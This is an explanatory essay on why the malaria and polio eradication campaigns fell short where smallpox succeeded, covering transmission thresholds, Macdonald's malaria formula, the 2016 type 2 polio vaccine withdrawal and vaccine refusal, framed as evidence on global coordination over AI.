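# The malaria and polio eradication campaigns as evidence about global coordination on AI

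## What eradication requires, and why smallpox was a favourable case

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The World Health Organization (WHO) led the campaign that ended it in the 1970s, with support from both the United States and the Soviet Union. Advocates of cooperation on other global dangers, including advanced AI, cite the campaign as proof that the world can unite against a shared threat. Two other campaigns had similar backing but fell short. WHO gave up its malaria programme of 1955–1969, and the polio initiative that began in 1988 was still unfinished in December 2026. What do they show about how far the smallpox example applies to other dangers?

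In *Smallpox Eradication*, a study of cooperation between rival powers, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington presents the smallpox campaign as a model. It also counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, of which only the one against smallpox succeeded. The campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria failed. Those against polio and Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, were still running when CSIS made the count.

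### Control, elimination and eradication

Control means reducing a disease to a tolerable level by measures that must continue indefinitely. Elimination means ending transmission of a disease in one country or region, where measures must continue to prevent its return. Eradication means permanently ending transmission worldwide, so that control measures can stop. These definitions follow those from a 1997 workshop in Dahlem, Germany. Walter Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* gives diarrhoeal diseases as an example of control, measles and polio as examples of eliminating an infection, and smallpox as the example of eradication.

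Health officials have often used the words more loosely. Miller, Barrett and Henderson complain in *Control and Eradication* that some programmes promise to eliminate a disease "as a public health threat" when they aim only to reduce illness to an acceptable level, which is control. D. A. Henderson directed WHO's smallpox campaign, and Scott Barrett is an economist who studies why countries do or do not cooperate.

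A malaria control programme that gets only halfway to its target still reduces illness, but eradication requires ending transmission everywhere. As long as one chain of transmission survives, travellers can carry the disease back to places that had ended it, so every country has to keep vaccinating and watching for cases. Health services in the Americas interrupted measles transmission several times, but imported cases restarted it.

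In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett treats the extra cost of eradication as an investment, because the only reason to prefer eradication to very good control is that vaccination can one day stop. A campaign that stalls after removing 99.9 per cent of cases may have saved many lives, but it has spent the extra money and still cannot stop vaccinating.

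### The immunity threshold

How hard it is to break every chain depends first on how readily the disease spreads. Epidemiologists measure this with the basic reproduction number, R0: the average number of people one case infects where nobody is immune and nothing is done. Suppose that people mix evenly and that a share p of them is immune. Then a share p of the contacts who would have caught the disease escape it, and the number whom one case actually infects falls to

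R = (1 − p) × R0

Transmission dies out when R stays below one, so the immune share has to exceed

1 − 1/R0

With an R0 of 5, one case among people with no immunity infects five others. If 80 per cent of people are immune, four of those five are protected and each case infects only one other person. Any immunity beyond that makes each generation of cases smaller than the last.

Smallpox was close to this example. *Protecting the Herd*, a review of mass vaccination, puts its R0 at 4.9, and Pennington (2021), in *Herd immunity*, cites a threshold of 70 to 80 per cent from the standard textbook on the subject. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, gives an R0 of about 6 for polio and one that can be more than twice as large for measles. These imply thresholds of roughly 83 per cent for polio and more than 90 per cent for measles. The thresholds are the share of people who must be immune,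 so the share vaccinated has to be higher. If a vaccine protects nine recipients in ten, a programme must vaccinate 89 per cent of the population to make 80 per cent immune.

The weak part of the formula is its assumption that people mix evenly. WHO's early plan for smallpox relied on a similar assumption. It expected the disease to disappear if 80 per cent of the people in an affected area were vaccinated within four or five years. India had reached that coverage by 1973, yet it recorded 88,114 cases that year. Pennington links the persistence of smallpox in vaccinated districts to crowding, which gives each case more contacts and so raises R0. National coverage can also be above the threshold while some towns or groups are well below it. Pennington therefore rejects the common belief that herd immunity, the protection that unvaccinated people have when most of those around them are immune,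 ended smallpox, and the Indian figures support this conclusion.

### How the smallpox campaign worked

What ended smallpox was a different method, and it depended on the biology of this particular disease.

Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, infects only humans. Yellow fever shows why that matters. The Rockefeller Foundation set out to eradicate yellow fever in 1915, and by 1928 transmission in the Americas appeared to have stopped. Cases then returned, and by 1932 it was clear that people were catching the disease from an animal source that work among humans could not remove. The source turned out to be forest monkeys.

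Smallpox also left few hidden cases. Almost everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, which villagers and briefly trained searchers could recognise without a laboratory. The virus did not linger in people who recovered, as hepatitis B can, and survivors were immune for life. Smallpox spread slowly, too. People usually fell ill 10 to 14 days after infection and, as the Center for Global Development notes, were likely to be in bed by the time they became infectious, so they tended to infect few others.

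The vaccine also made eradication easier. One dose gave long-lasting immunity. Until the 1960s most smallpox vaccine was a liquid that heat could spoil within days. The freeze-dried form described in *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* withstood 37°C for at least a month, so vaccinators could carry it to places without refrigeration. A two-pronged needle allowed people without medical training to give the vaccine, and they could check their own work by looking for a "take", the visible skin reaction that a successful vaccination produced. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020) lists these properties of the virus and vaccine among the reasons eradication succeeded.

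These features of smallpox meant that the campaign could stop trying to vaccinate everyone. WHO's member states had resolved to eradicate the disease in 1959, but progress was slow. In 1967, after a narrow vote the year before, WHO began the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, which came to rely on surveillance, the continuous search for cases or traces of a disease. When searchers found a patient, they isolated that person, then traced, vaccinated and quarantined everyone who had been in close contact. Epidemiologists call this ring vaccination. William Foege, an American doctor who worked on the campaign in Nigeria, compares it to fighting a house fire by putting water on the burning house rather than on its neighbours.

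Each step used one of the features above. The rash let teams find nearly every chain of transmission, and no chains continued in animals because smallpox had no animal host. The disease spread slowly enough for teams to reach patients' contacts in time to protect them with a single dose. The teams brought R below one by vaccinating only the people whom current patients could infect and keeping the patients away from everybody else. Pennington reports that this stopped transmission even where vaccination coverage was far below 80 per cent.

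The final outbreak was a hard test of the method. The last natural case of variola major, the deadlier form of smallpox, occurred in Bangladesh in October 1975. In September 1976 the milder form, variola minor, appeared in Somalia after 14 years of apparent absence, and investigators never found its source. *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977* (Khan, Williams and colleagues, 2026) transcribes the handwritten case lists and counts 3,255 cases. Somalia and WHO increased field staff from 381 in March 1977 to 3,301 in June. They also paid 200 Somali shillings each to the first person to report an outbreak that a laboratory then confirmed and to the health worker who verified it, though the reward was less effective at finding cases among nomads. The world's last natural case occurred in October 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980.

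The leaders of the smallpox campaign did not treat it as a template for other diseases. According to Miller and colleagues, they warned that smallpox was unique among the candidates, and Henderson foresaw no other disease that the world could eradicate.

### Eradication as a weakest-link good

Favourable biology makes eradication possible, but countries still have to carry it out. Economists call eradication a global public good because every country benefits, whether or not it paid, and one country's benefit takes nothing from another's. Each government is therefore tempted to leave the work to others. How much harm this does depends on how the good is produced, and Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods on that basis. The table below is condensed from one in the book, as reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI.

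| Class | What supply depends on | Examples | Is enforcing an agreement difficult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Asteroid defence, new knowledge | Not normally |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort by any country | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless coordination alone is enough |
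| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear testing | Yes |

A fifth class, coordination, covers shared standards such as those for measuring time, which countries have good reason to follow once enough others do.

One campaign can involve several classes. The knowledge of how to make polio vaccine was a single best effort. Researchers in the United States developed it with money from an American charity, and every country could then use it. But in Barrett's model, the world eradicates a disease only if the lowest immunised share in any country where the disease circulates, min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ), reaches the threshold, so extra vaccination in Sweden cannot make up for a shortfall in Somalia. With climate change, extra emissions cuts in one country can make up for a shortfall in another, because a tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same wherever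 a country avoids emitting it. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, observes that the world could limit warming without any help from Monaco.

The weakest link in an eradication campaign may be a country that is willing to eliminate the disease. Barrett's *Eradication versus control* distinguishes two situations that look alike from outside. In one, a country gains nothing by eliminating the disease while it persists abroad, but does gain once all the others have eliminated it. Each government then needs only the assurance that the rest will act. In the other, the last country would still lose by eliminating the disease, even though the world as a whole would gain. Somebody then has to compel or pay that country, and WHO has no power to compel it. Success elsewhere can also weaken the last country's reason to vaccinate, because it lowers the risk of imported infection.

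In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett counts smallpox among the "relatively easy" successes of international cooperation. He estimates that eradication saved the United States about $150 million a year, worth some $5 billion over time. International funding for the whole campaign was about $100 million, so the United States would have profited even if it had paid all of that itself. India stood to gain about as much each year, mainly from avoided infections, and had already tried to eliminate smallpox alone, but it lacked technical and managerial expertise. Yet the campaign was short of money throughout. By Henderson's account, cash contributions from all donors came to less than $200,000 a year over the first seven years. Barrett also stresses that the campaign nearly failed.

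An eradication campaign fails if any one country fails, so the whole effort can be in doubt even when each country is likely to succeed. Suppose a campaign has to succeed in 100 countries and each has a 99 per cent chance, independent of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. For that overall chance to reach 90 per cent, each country would need a chance of about 99.9 per cent.

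In practice, countries' chances of success are linked. Infections cross borders, as when smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it. Countries also rely on the same vaccine and international funds, so a problem with either sets many of them back at once. Because successes also tend to occur together, the chance that all 100 countries succeed rises above 37 per cent, up to 99 per cent if they all succeed or fail together. The last country's weakening incentive to eliminate the disease lowers that chance. A country that fails one year can try again the next while money and patience last, so the 99 per cent for each country is best read as its chance of finishing before they run out.

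Equal odds are also a simplification. If 99 countries are certain to succeed and one has an even chance, the chance that all 100 succeed is 50 per cent, and work in the other 99 can improve it only by helping that one. Barrett applies the same point to places smaller than countries, arguing that eradication depends on the locality with the least favourable conditions. He suggested in 2004 that for polio this might be a single Nigerian state, Kano.

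## The malaria programme, 1955–1969: how it was meant to work and why it was abandoned

In 1955 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, approved the Global Malaria Eradication Programme by an overwhelming majority. This campaign was already under way when the member states took up smallpox in 1959, and it was the larger of the two. Malaria had few of the features that later helped the smallpox teams. Mosquitoes carry the parasite between people, there was no vaccine, and people who recovered could catch the disease again. In much of Africa most infected adults have no symptoms, so searchers could not find the infection by looking at people. The programme therefore targeted mosquitoes.

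### Spraying, then searching

The programme relied mainly on DDT, an insecticide that came into use in the early 1940s. Many malaria mosquitoes rest on an indoor wall after biting, and a wall coated with DDT kills them. In the 1930s, health workers had sprayed walls with pyrethrum, a plant extract, but they had to repeat it every week. DDT needed spraying only once or twice a year, which made it practical to cover large rural areas. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that national programmes soon found that spraying could stop transmission, and that malaria did not always return when the spraying ended.

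The hope of eradication depended on that second finding. If spraying held transmission down for long enough, the parasites in people would die out, and mosquitoes that came back later would have no parasites to carry, so the mosquitoes themselves did not have to be exterminated.

WHO's Expert Committee on Malaria turned the idea into a plan in 1956. The plan began with a preparatory phase, followed by an attack phase in which teams sprayed every house in the malarious area for roughly three to five years. Spraying then stopped and the consolidation phase began, in which workers went from house to house looking for remaining infections and clinics reported any they found. An official of UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency and a major backer, expected this phase to last three years. Once local transmission had ended, the country entered the maintenance phase, in which its ordinary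 health services only had to catch cases that travellers brought in.

The move from spraying to searching was the riskiest point in the plan, and the committee at first described it loosely, advising a more intensive search once cases had fallen to "manageable proportions". Campaign managers wanted numbers, so the committee said that spraying could end when a year's recorded cases fell below 0.5 per 1,000 inhabitants, a threshold that a later report lowered to 0.1. Laboratories also had to examine blood from more than 10 per cent of the population each year, to ensure that a low count was not just the result of too little testing, and fewer than 5 per cent of the samples could contain parasites. In a district of a million people, the stricter rule meant fewer than 100 cases from more than 100,000 samples. The committee insisted that local experience should also guide the decision, but managers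 soon treated the figures as the test for ending spraying.

The timetable was short partly because mosquitoes were already becoming resistant to DDT. Resistance appeared in Greece in 1951, as DDT came into wide use, and advocates argued that the world should eradicate malaria before losing its best weapon. Critics at the 1955 Assembly doubted that the plan could work in vast areas with poor roads and no public health service. They also warned that people who went several years without malaria would lose their immunity and be in greater danger if spraying then lapsed.

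### Macdonald's formula

George Macdonald, a British malaria scientist who helped to write the committee's plan, also supplied its theory. Ronald Ross, who showed in 1897 that mosquitoes transmit malaria, had worked out that transmission would end if they became scarce enough. According to Smith, Battle and colleagues (2012), in *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control*, Macdonald's critical insight was how much depended on the length of a mosquito's life. Lines, Whitty and Hanson (2007), in *Prospects for Eradication and Elimination of Malaria*, give the simplest form of his formula for the basic reproduction number:

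R0 = (m × a² × pⁿ) ÷ (r × (−ln p))

Here m is the number of female mosquitoes per person, a is the number of times each one bites a human per day, and p is a mosquito's chance of surviving each day. The number of days the parasite needs to mature inside the mosquito is n, and r is the share of infected people who recover each day.

The formula's terms describe how the parasite passes from one person to the next. An infected person stays infected for 1/r days on average and is bitten m × a times per day. A mosquito that picks up the parasite cannot pass it on until n days later, and its chance of living that long is pⁿ. If it does, it lives for another 1/(−ln p) days on average and bites people a times per day. The biting rate is squared because the parasite needs two bites, one to enter the mosquito and one to leave it.

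Halving the number of mosquitoes halves R0, but shortening their lives can reduce it far more. A mosquito that feeds every two or three days enters several houses while the parasite matures, and if the walls are coated with insecticide it has to survive every visit. *Malaria control and senescence* (2015) isolates the part of the formula that depends on survival, pⁿ/(−ln p), which gives the average number of days on which an infected mosquito can pass the parasite on. If the parasite takes 10 days to mature (n = 10) and a mosquito has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each day (p = 0.9), the result is 3.3 days. If spraying lowers p to 0.7, the result is 0.08 days, about 42 times less. A programme that reduced only the number of mosquitoes would have to remove nearly 98 per cent of them to achieve the same reduction.

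The table applies this to two places that differ only in R0. The last two columns give R after spraying begins, assuming nobody is immune.

| Daily survival p | Share of mosquitoes alive after 10 days | Infectious days per infected mosquito | R where R0 is 20 | R where R0 is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no spraying) | 35% | 3.3 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.48 | 2.9 | 145 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.08 | 0.5 | 24 |
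| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.4 |

Lowering p to 0.7 ends transmission where R0 is 20. Where R0 is 1,000, spraying of the same quality leaves each case infecting about 24 others. To end transmission there, p would have to fall below about 0.54, with nearly half of all mosquitoes dying every day.

Southern Europe was much closer to the first case. Winters interrupted transmission, R0 was comparatively low, and house spraying was enough. Lowland equatorial Africa was closer to the second. Lines and colleagues put R0 there mostly between 100 and 1,000, compared with about 1 in most of Asia. They attributed the difference to the main African malaria mosquitoes, which are long-lived and take almost all their blood from humans. They thought the formula was sound but the planners gave too little weight to how high R0 was in Africa.

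The formula also assumes that every mosquito runs the same risk, but mosquitoes that rest outdoors may never touch the insecticide. If a tenth of all mosquitoes avoid it, R cannot fall below a tenth of R0, however deadly the sprayed walls are. The minimum is 2 where R0 is 20, and 100 where R0 is 1,000.

### The Garki project

WHO put the method to its hardest test in the Garki district of northern Nigeria between 1969 and 1976. Earlier spraying trials in West and East Africa had greatly reduced malaria but had never stopped transmission. *Setting the scene and generating evidence for malaria elimination in Southern Mozambique* describes how researchers in Garki compared seven rounds of spraying with the insecticide propoxur alone against the same spraying combined with mass drug treatment. Some villages received 9 rounds of drugs over two years and others 23. According to Lines and colleagues,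 no expense was spared, and the teams took great care to spray completely and offered the drugs to everyone.

Spraying in the trial cut the mosquitoes' capacity to transmit malaria by 90 per cent, yet new cases fell by only 25 per cent, according to *Introduction*, an overview of research on releasing sterile mosquitoes in Africa. In some villages, transmission before the trial was almost 200 times the level at which it would die out, so a 90 per cent cut still left it at almost 20 times that level, enough to go on infecting nearly everyone. The overview attributes the shortfall mainly to mosquitoes that rested outdoors after feeding.

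Spraying and drugs together did much better, cutting the share of people infected from around 50 per cent to below 5 per cent. But *Resurgent and delayed malaria* notes that malaria quickly returned to its earlier level once the measures stopped. WHO's experts concluded that the best available tools could not interrupt transmission in West Africa even in ideal conditions. Garki was one district, but its result agreed with those of the earlier trials and is hard to blame on poor management or a lack of commitment.

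### Where the plan broke down

By then the programme had largely left out tropical Africa, where it was weakest, and had no workable plan for the region. One of the main objections at the 1955 Assembly was that nobody knew how to deal with malaria there, and in January 1957 WHO's regional director for Africa reported the region's "temporary exclusion" from the eradication plans. *Re-imagining the control of malaria in tropical Africa during the early years* (2015) points out that most of the region was still under colonial rule and had little political weight. It argues that WHO could have taken up methods that specialists had recommended since the 1930s, such as making treatment widely available and teaching villagers to protect themselves. In 1962 WHO started a "pre-eradication programme", mainly for Africa, to build the health services that consolidation would need, but it had no model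 of what the minimum service should look like. In 1969 about 220 million Africans lived in originally malarious areas, and little more than 4 million of them were in areas where malaria had been eliminated.

Outside Africa the programme made rapid progress at first, but resistance to DDT spread among mosquitoes. In 1960 researchers confirmed that some parasites could survive chloroquine, the standard drug, after doctors in Venezuela and Thailand had reported treatment failures. Campaign managers gave this little weight because they expected spraying to end transmission anyway. Then investigators confirmed that mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding the insecticide. The programme did not acknowledge until the mid-1960s that it had "problem areas" where complete spraying was not enough.

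Its managers were badly placed to respond, because the plan allowed for so little variation. The Expert Committee had assumed that the necessary knowledge already existed and that local departures from the plan would endanger it. Countries received international money only if they adopted both the goal and WHO's method. Many set up malaria organisations outside their health services and dropped older measures such as draining breeding sites. WHO trained new, preferably young, staff in place of experienced specialists who might want to adapt the plan. *A Research Agenda for Malaria Eradication* adds that nobody had planned how to evaluate or update the programme's design. China largely ignored WHO's prescriptions and eliminated malaria from most of its territory by relying on local health workers to search thoroughly for cases.

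Research also declined, because there seemed little reason to study a disease that was expected to disappear soon, or to train new specialists in it. Funding shrank even for work on insecticides and drugs. Research recovered in the second half of the 1960s, largely because the US army, fighting in Vietnam, needed medicines against drug-resistant malaria. The programme therefore had few alternatives when its standard tools began to fail.

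The programme also depended on American money, which had made up more than 85 per cent of WHO's special account for malaria. The American case for the programme had been partly political, with the malaria specialist Paul Russell arguing that the disease left communities open to "political germs". When the payments stopped in 1963, WHO could give far less technical help. Separate American aid had supplied India with DDT, and when that ended India could not make or buy enough, falling more than 30 per cent short in 1965–66. *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history* (Baird, 2019) reports that India had an estimated 75 million cases in 1947, fewer than 50,000 in 1961 and 6.5 million in 1976.

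### Ceylon and the decision of 1969

The most damaging reversal came in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, which malaria specialists had regarded as a model. The island had 2.8 million cases in 1946. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reports that house spraying had cut the total to 17 by 1963, 11 of them from abroad. In 1964 Ceylon moved from the attack phase to the consolidation phase and stopped spraying. Cases rose from 150 that year to 538,000 in 1969, an average increase of roughly fivefold a year.

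Ceylon's seventeen cases among some ten million people were far below even the stricter threshold, so on that measure it was ready to stop. But the thresholds measured how much malaria was left, not how fast it would spread from the next undetected case. Mosquitoes remained, and people were moving around the island for mining and farming. Surveillance had weakened, and Nájera and colleagues note that the system failed to react to four years of clear deterioration before the epidemic. Officials also had not allowed for Ceylon's periodic epidemics, which specialists had known about for 30 years.

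Other countries had setbacks like Ceylon's. By 1967 more and more areas were going back from consolidation to spraying, and the World Health Assembly asked for a review of the whole strategy. In July 1969 it accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria in the near future. For them it called control "a necessary and valid step towards the ultimate goal of eradication". The Assembly kept the goal but dropped the deadline, which had justified the expense. India had spent 35 per cent of its health budget on malaria control in the 1960s, far more than the disease's share of illness would have warranted without the promise of ending it permanently.

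When eradication was abandoned, UNICEF and other large donors moved their money to general health programmes rather than to malaria control, although even the failed African trials had brought large benefits. Infant deaths fell by about half in every trial that measured them. In the 1970s, rising oil prices also made insecticides more expensive. Lines and colleagues give a technical reason for not simply continuing to spray, which is that mosquitoes in India had become resistant to one insecticide after another faster than chemists could replace them. Baird puts more blame on the planners, who had prepared no fallback because they had not considered that the campaign might fail.

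### Resurgences and lasting gains

Published accounts have linked malaria's resurgences to weakened control programmes more often than to technical problems such as resistance to insecticides or drugs. Cohen and colleagues searched the literature for places where malaria had risen again after control measures had suppressed it, and found 75 such resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. The accounts linked 68 (91 per cent) at least partly to a weakened control programme, most often because money ran short, and 24 (32 per cent) to resistance. Funding was often cut because control had succeeded. Thailand lost its foreign aid for malaria control in 1970, after the share of blood samples with parasites had fallen to 1.7 per cent. Within six years the share had risen to 8 per cent.

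Lines and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the programme as a whole, ranking donor fatigue behind technical problems. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because malaria can resurge only where control has first worked. The review therefore mostly leaves out places where spraying never came close to stopping transmission, as in much of Africa. It can explain why countries lost their gains, but it offers little evidence on whether the campaign could have reached zero everywhere. Its percentages also rest on thin evidence. Only 16 per cent of the suggested causes came with any detailed analysis, although weakened programmes were the most common explanation among those too.

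Other places eliminated malaria and kept it out. Baird reports that 0.7 billion of the 1.8 billion people who lived with malaria in 1955 were in areas that had ended transmission by 1969. Cohen and colleagues cite a count of 50 successful elimination programmes, most from the campaign years, and found later resurgences in only four. Some of these countries might have succeeded without a global campaign. Most of the territory that became free of malaria already had a working control programme, and the countries on WHO's register of eliminations had not been highly malarious to begin with. Taiwan is a stronger example of what the campaign could do, because it had high potential for transmission and relied on foreign money, yet malaria did not return.

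Malaria still caused an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, up from 273 million cases the year before (Gulf Times, *WHO publishes malaria report 2025 showing deaths increase in 2024*). Control saves many lives without ending transmission. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) estimates that the world averted 14 million malaria deaths between 2000 and 2024. Cases can still rise sharply in countries close to elimination, as they did in Botswana, from 290 in 2024 to 2,451 in 2025 (allAfrica, *Botswana Records Sharp Rise in Malaria Cases*, 2026).

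Elimination has continued country by country. AMR Insights' *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports that WHO has certified 47 countries and one territory as malaria-free. One of them is Sri Lanka, which recorded its last locally acquired case in 2012 and was certified in 2016, more than half a century after it first got down to 17 cases. Its health services still have to look for malaria in people arriving from abroad.

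## The polio initiative since 1988: why the last cases have been so hard to end

In 1988, nineteen years after dropping its deadline for malaria, the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. Polio is a viral disease that mostly strikes children under five and can paralyse them for life. The usual estimate is that there were about 350,000 cases a year in 125 countries at the time. Pakistan still had an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s, and Afghanistan about 2,000, according to Outbreak News Today's *Afghanistan reports 4 more wild poliovirus* (2026). WHO, UNICEF, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Rotary International, a federation of service clubs, formed the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI). The Gates Foundation joined later.

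By 2000 annual cases had fallen by about 99 per cent. The effort to end the rest has already lasted more than twice as long. Poliovirus has three types, and immunity to one gives little protection against the others. Wild virus, meaning virus that descends from natural strains, last appeared as type 2 in India in 1999 and as type 3 in Nigeria in 2012. Only wild type 1 remains. Africa has been officially free of it since 2020, apart from a few imported cases, and it is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

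After 2000, GPEI set and missed targets of 2005, the end of 2012 and the end of 2014. In January 2023 the target was the end of that year, according to WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fourth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023). By March 2024 WHO aimed to stop wild transmission and certify the result by 2026, but it moved that to 2027 in its *Statement of the fortieth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024). Certification has to come after the last case because inspectors want to see a long search that finds nothing. At the time of the committee's forty-fifth meeting (2026), the goal was to interrupt wild transmission in 2026 and stop outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus by 2028. Afghanistan and Pakistan were still reporting wild cases in December 2026.

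### Hidden infections and imperfect vaccines

According to WHO's *Poliomyelitis (polio)*, poliovirus spreads mainly through traces of faeces and multiplies in the intestine. It causes paralysis only if it invades the nervous system, which wild type 1 does in about one infection in 200. Most of the other infected children have no symptoms. One paralysed child therefore suggests some 200 infections, and by the time a laboratory has confirmed the case, the virus may have reached another district. Vaccinating a ring of contacts, as the smallpox teams did, would come too late. Polio campaigns instead try to vaccinate every young child across a wide area, several times a year.

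Investigators test the stools of children who develop sudden limp paralysis. They also test sewage, which can reveal the virus where nobody is paralysed. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists three detections of wild poliovirus type 1 in Germany in 2025 and no cases there. So a year without paralysed children in a district is weak evidence that the virus has gone.

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. It is cheap, volunteers can give it as drops, and it builds immunity in the gut, where the virus multiplies. But one dose often fails, especially where children have many other gut infections. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, Grassly and colleagues (2007) estimated that each dose of the standard three-type vaccine protected only 11 per cent of children against type 1 poliovirus, compared with 30 per cent for a vaccine containing type 1 alone.

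A programme needs to give each child about fifteen doses of the first vaccine, or five of the second, to make 83 per cent of children immune, assuming each dose works independently of the others. That is the level of immunity needed to stop transmission when R0 is 6, and crowded Uttar Pradesh probably needed a higher one. India used the narrower vaccines in very frequent campaigns and recorded its last wild polio case in January 2011.

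The injected vaccine contains killed virus, so it cannot start an outbreak. It protects well against paralysis but produces little immunity in the gut, so a vaccinated child can still catch the virus and pass it on. Israel relied on the injected vaccine alone from 2005. In 2013 its laboratories found wild poliovirus type 1 in sewage, and the virus circulated for months without paralysing anyone. Israel brought back the oral vaccine to stop it.

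### How the oral vaccine can start an outbreak

The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can itself spread, and in the wrong conditions it recovers the ability to paralyse:

1. A vaccinated child sheds the weakened virus in the stool for several weeks.
2. Other children pick it up. Where most children are immune the chain soon ends, and it may even immunise a few whom the vaccinators missed.
3. Where few are immune, the virus keeps passing from child to child and mutating. Some mutations undo the small number of changes that made the vaccine strain weak. The virus may also swap genetic material with related gut viruses.
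4. After roughly a year of this, the descendant can spread and paralyse much as wild virus does. Laboratories call it vaccine-derived once the gene for one of its surface proteins differs from the vaccine strain by more than 1 per cent, or 0.6 per cent for type 2.

The oral vaccine also paralyses a very small number of the children who receive it, or their close contacts, without any long chain of infection. Most rich countries that had ended transmission switched to the injected vaccine for this reason. Poorer countries with inadequate sanitation still needed the oral vaccine's gut immunity to keep wild virus out.

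As long as some places have low immunity and others use the live oral vaccine, the campaign can start new chains of transmission while it ends old ones. To complete eradication, every country must also stop using that vaccine.

### The 2016 withdrawal of type 2 vaccine

GPEI began by withdrawing the type 2 strain from the oral vaccine, for apparently good reasons. No one had found wild type 2 since 1999, yet the vaccine strain caused more than 90 per cent of cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks. By the estimates of the time, it also directly paralysed 100 to 200 people a year, and it weakened children's immune response to the other two strains.

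Between mid-April and early May 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the oral vaccine against all three types of poliovirus with one against only types 1 and 3. They had to switch together, because a country that kept using type 2 vaccine could export the strain to neighbours whose youngest children had no immunity to it. Planners expected a few type 2 outbreaks at first, which teams would end with type 2 vaccine from a stockpile, and they expected the risk to fade after a year or two. Every country was also to give infants at least one dose of injected vaccine, to protect them against paralysis if type 2 returned.

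The joint action succeeded, but the efforts that followed it failed. In some places vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus was already circulating unnoticed or had apparently stopped only recently. Manufacturers could not supply enough injected vaccine. The number of children without gut immunity to type 2 grew every month as more were born, and many outbreak campaigns were late, too small or of poor quality. A poor campaign with the stockpiled vaccine could end one outbreak but start another across the border. Vaccine-derived type 2 paralysed two people in 2016 and more than 1,000 in 2020.

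A 2024 draft of an independent evaluation commissioned by GPEI called the withdrawal "an unqualified failure". By its count, vaccine-derived type 2 had paralysed more than 3,300 children since 2016, and responding to the outbreaks had cost more than $1.8 billion. The first figure somewhat overstates the net harm, since keeping the old vaccine would have directly paralysed perhaps 100 to 200 people a year and started some outbreaks too. But the plan was supposed to bring type 2 paralysis close to zero. Governments had done what GPEI asked, almost all on time. The mistakes were forecasting wrongly how much immunity there was and how fast teams would respond, and changing course too slowly once the forecast proved wrong.

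Since 2021, countries have fought type 2 outbreaks mainly with a redesigned oral vaccine whose weakened virus is less likely to regain the ability to cause paralysis. The new vaccine has still started a few outbreaks in places with low vaccination coverage.

### Refusal and lack of access

Vaccination campaigns also need the consent of parents and of whoever controls the territory. In 2003 political and religious leaders in several states of northern Nigeria halted polio vaccination, alleging that the vaccine contained HIV or drugs to make Muslim girls infertile. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) links the suspicion partly to a drug trial that Pfizer ran in Kano during a meningitis epidemic in 1996. Children died in the trial, and families said nobody had properly asked for their consent.

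Kano state's boycott of polio vaccination lasted longest. It ended in July 2004, after about eleven months, when the state began using vaccine from Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country. Nigeria's wild polio cases rose from 202 in 2002 to more than 1,100 in 2006, and virus from northern Nigeria reached some 20 countries that had been free of polio, including Indonesia. The boycott does not account for the whole rise, because vaccination coverage in the north was poor both before and after it, but it does show how far the effects of one state government's decision could spread.

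People who refuse vaccination can be persuaded. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) describes a household head in Bauchi, another northern state, who thought foreign vaccines might be a plot to reduce the population. Campaigners asked an Islamic leader he respected to talk to him, and after several days the man agreed. Persuasion like this is slow for a programme that has to reach tens of millions of children, though Nigeria did eventually end wild polio.

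In Pakistan the suspicion had a basis in fact. During the hunt for Osama bin Laden, the CIA used a doctor to run a sham hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, hoping to obtain DNA from bin Laden's family. Newspapers revealed this in July 2011, and the Pakistani Taliban used it to discredit vaccinators generally. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann's *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022) measured how vaccination rates changed, including for polio. It compared children born early enough to have had their vaccines before the news with children born later, and tested whether the change was larger in districts where more people voted for Islamist parties, assuming the Taliban's message would have more effect there. Vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20 per cent for each standard deviation increase in support for those parties.

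The comparison cannot separate the effect of the CIA's operation from that of the propaganda about it, and it would miss any loss of trust that was equal in all districts. In 2012 militant commanders also banned vaccination in North and South Waziristan in protest at American drone strikes, and gunmen began killing vaccinators. Wild cases in Pakistan rose from 58 in 2012 to 306 in 2014. WIND-AM, an American radio station, reported in December 2025 that more than 200 polio workers and police guards had been killed in Pakistan since the 1990s.

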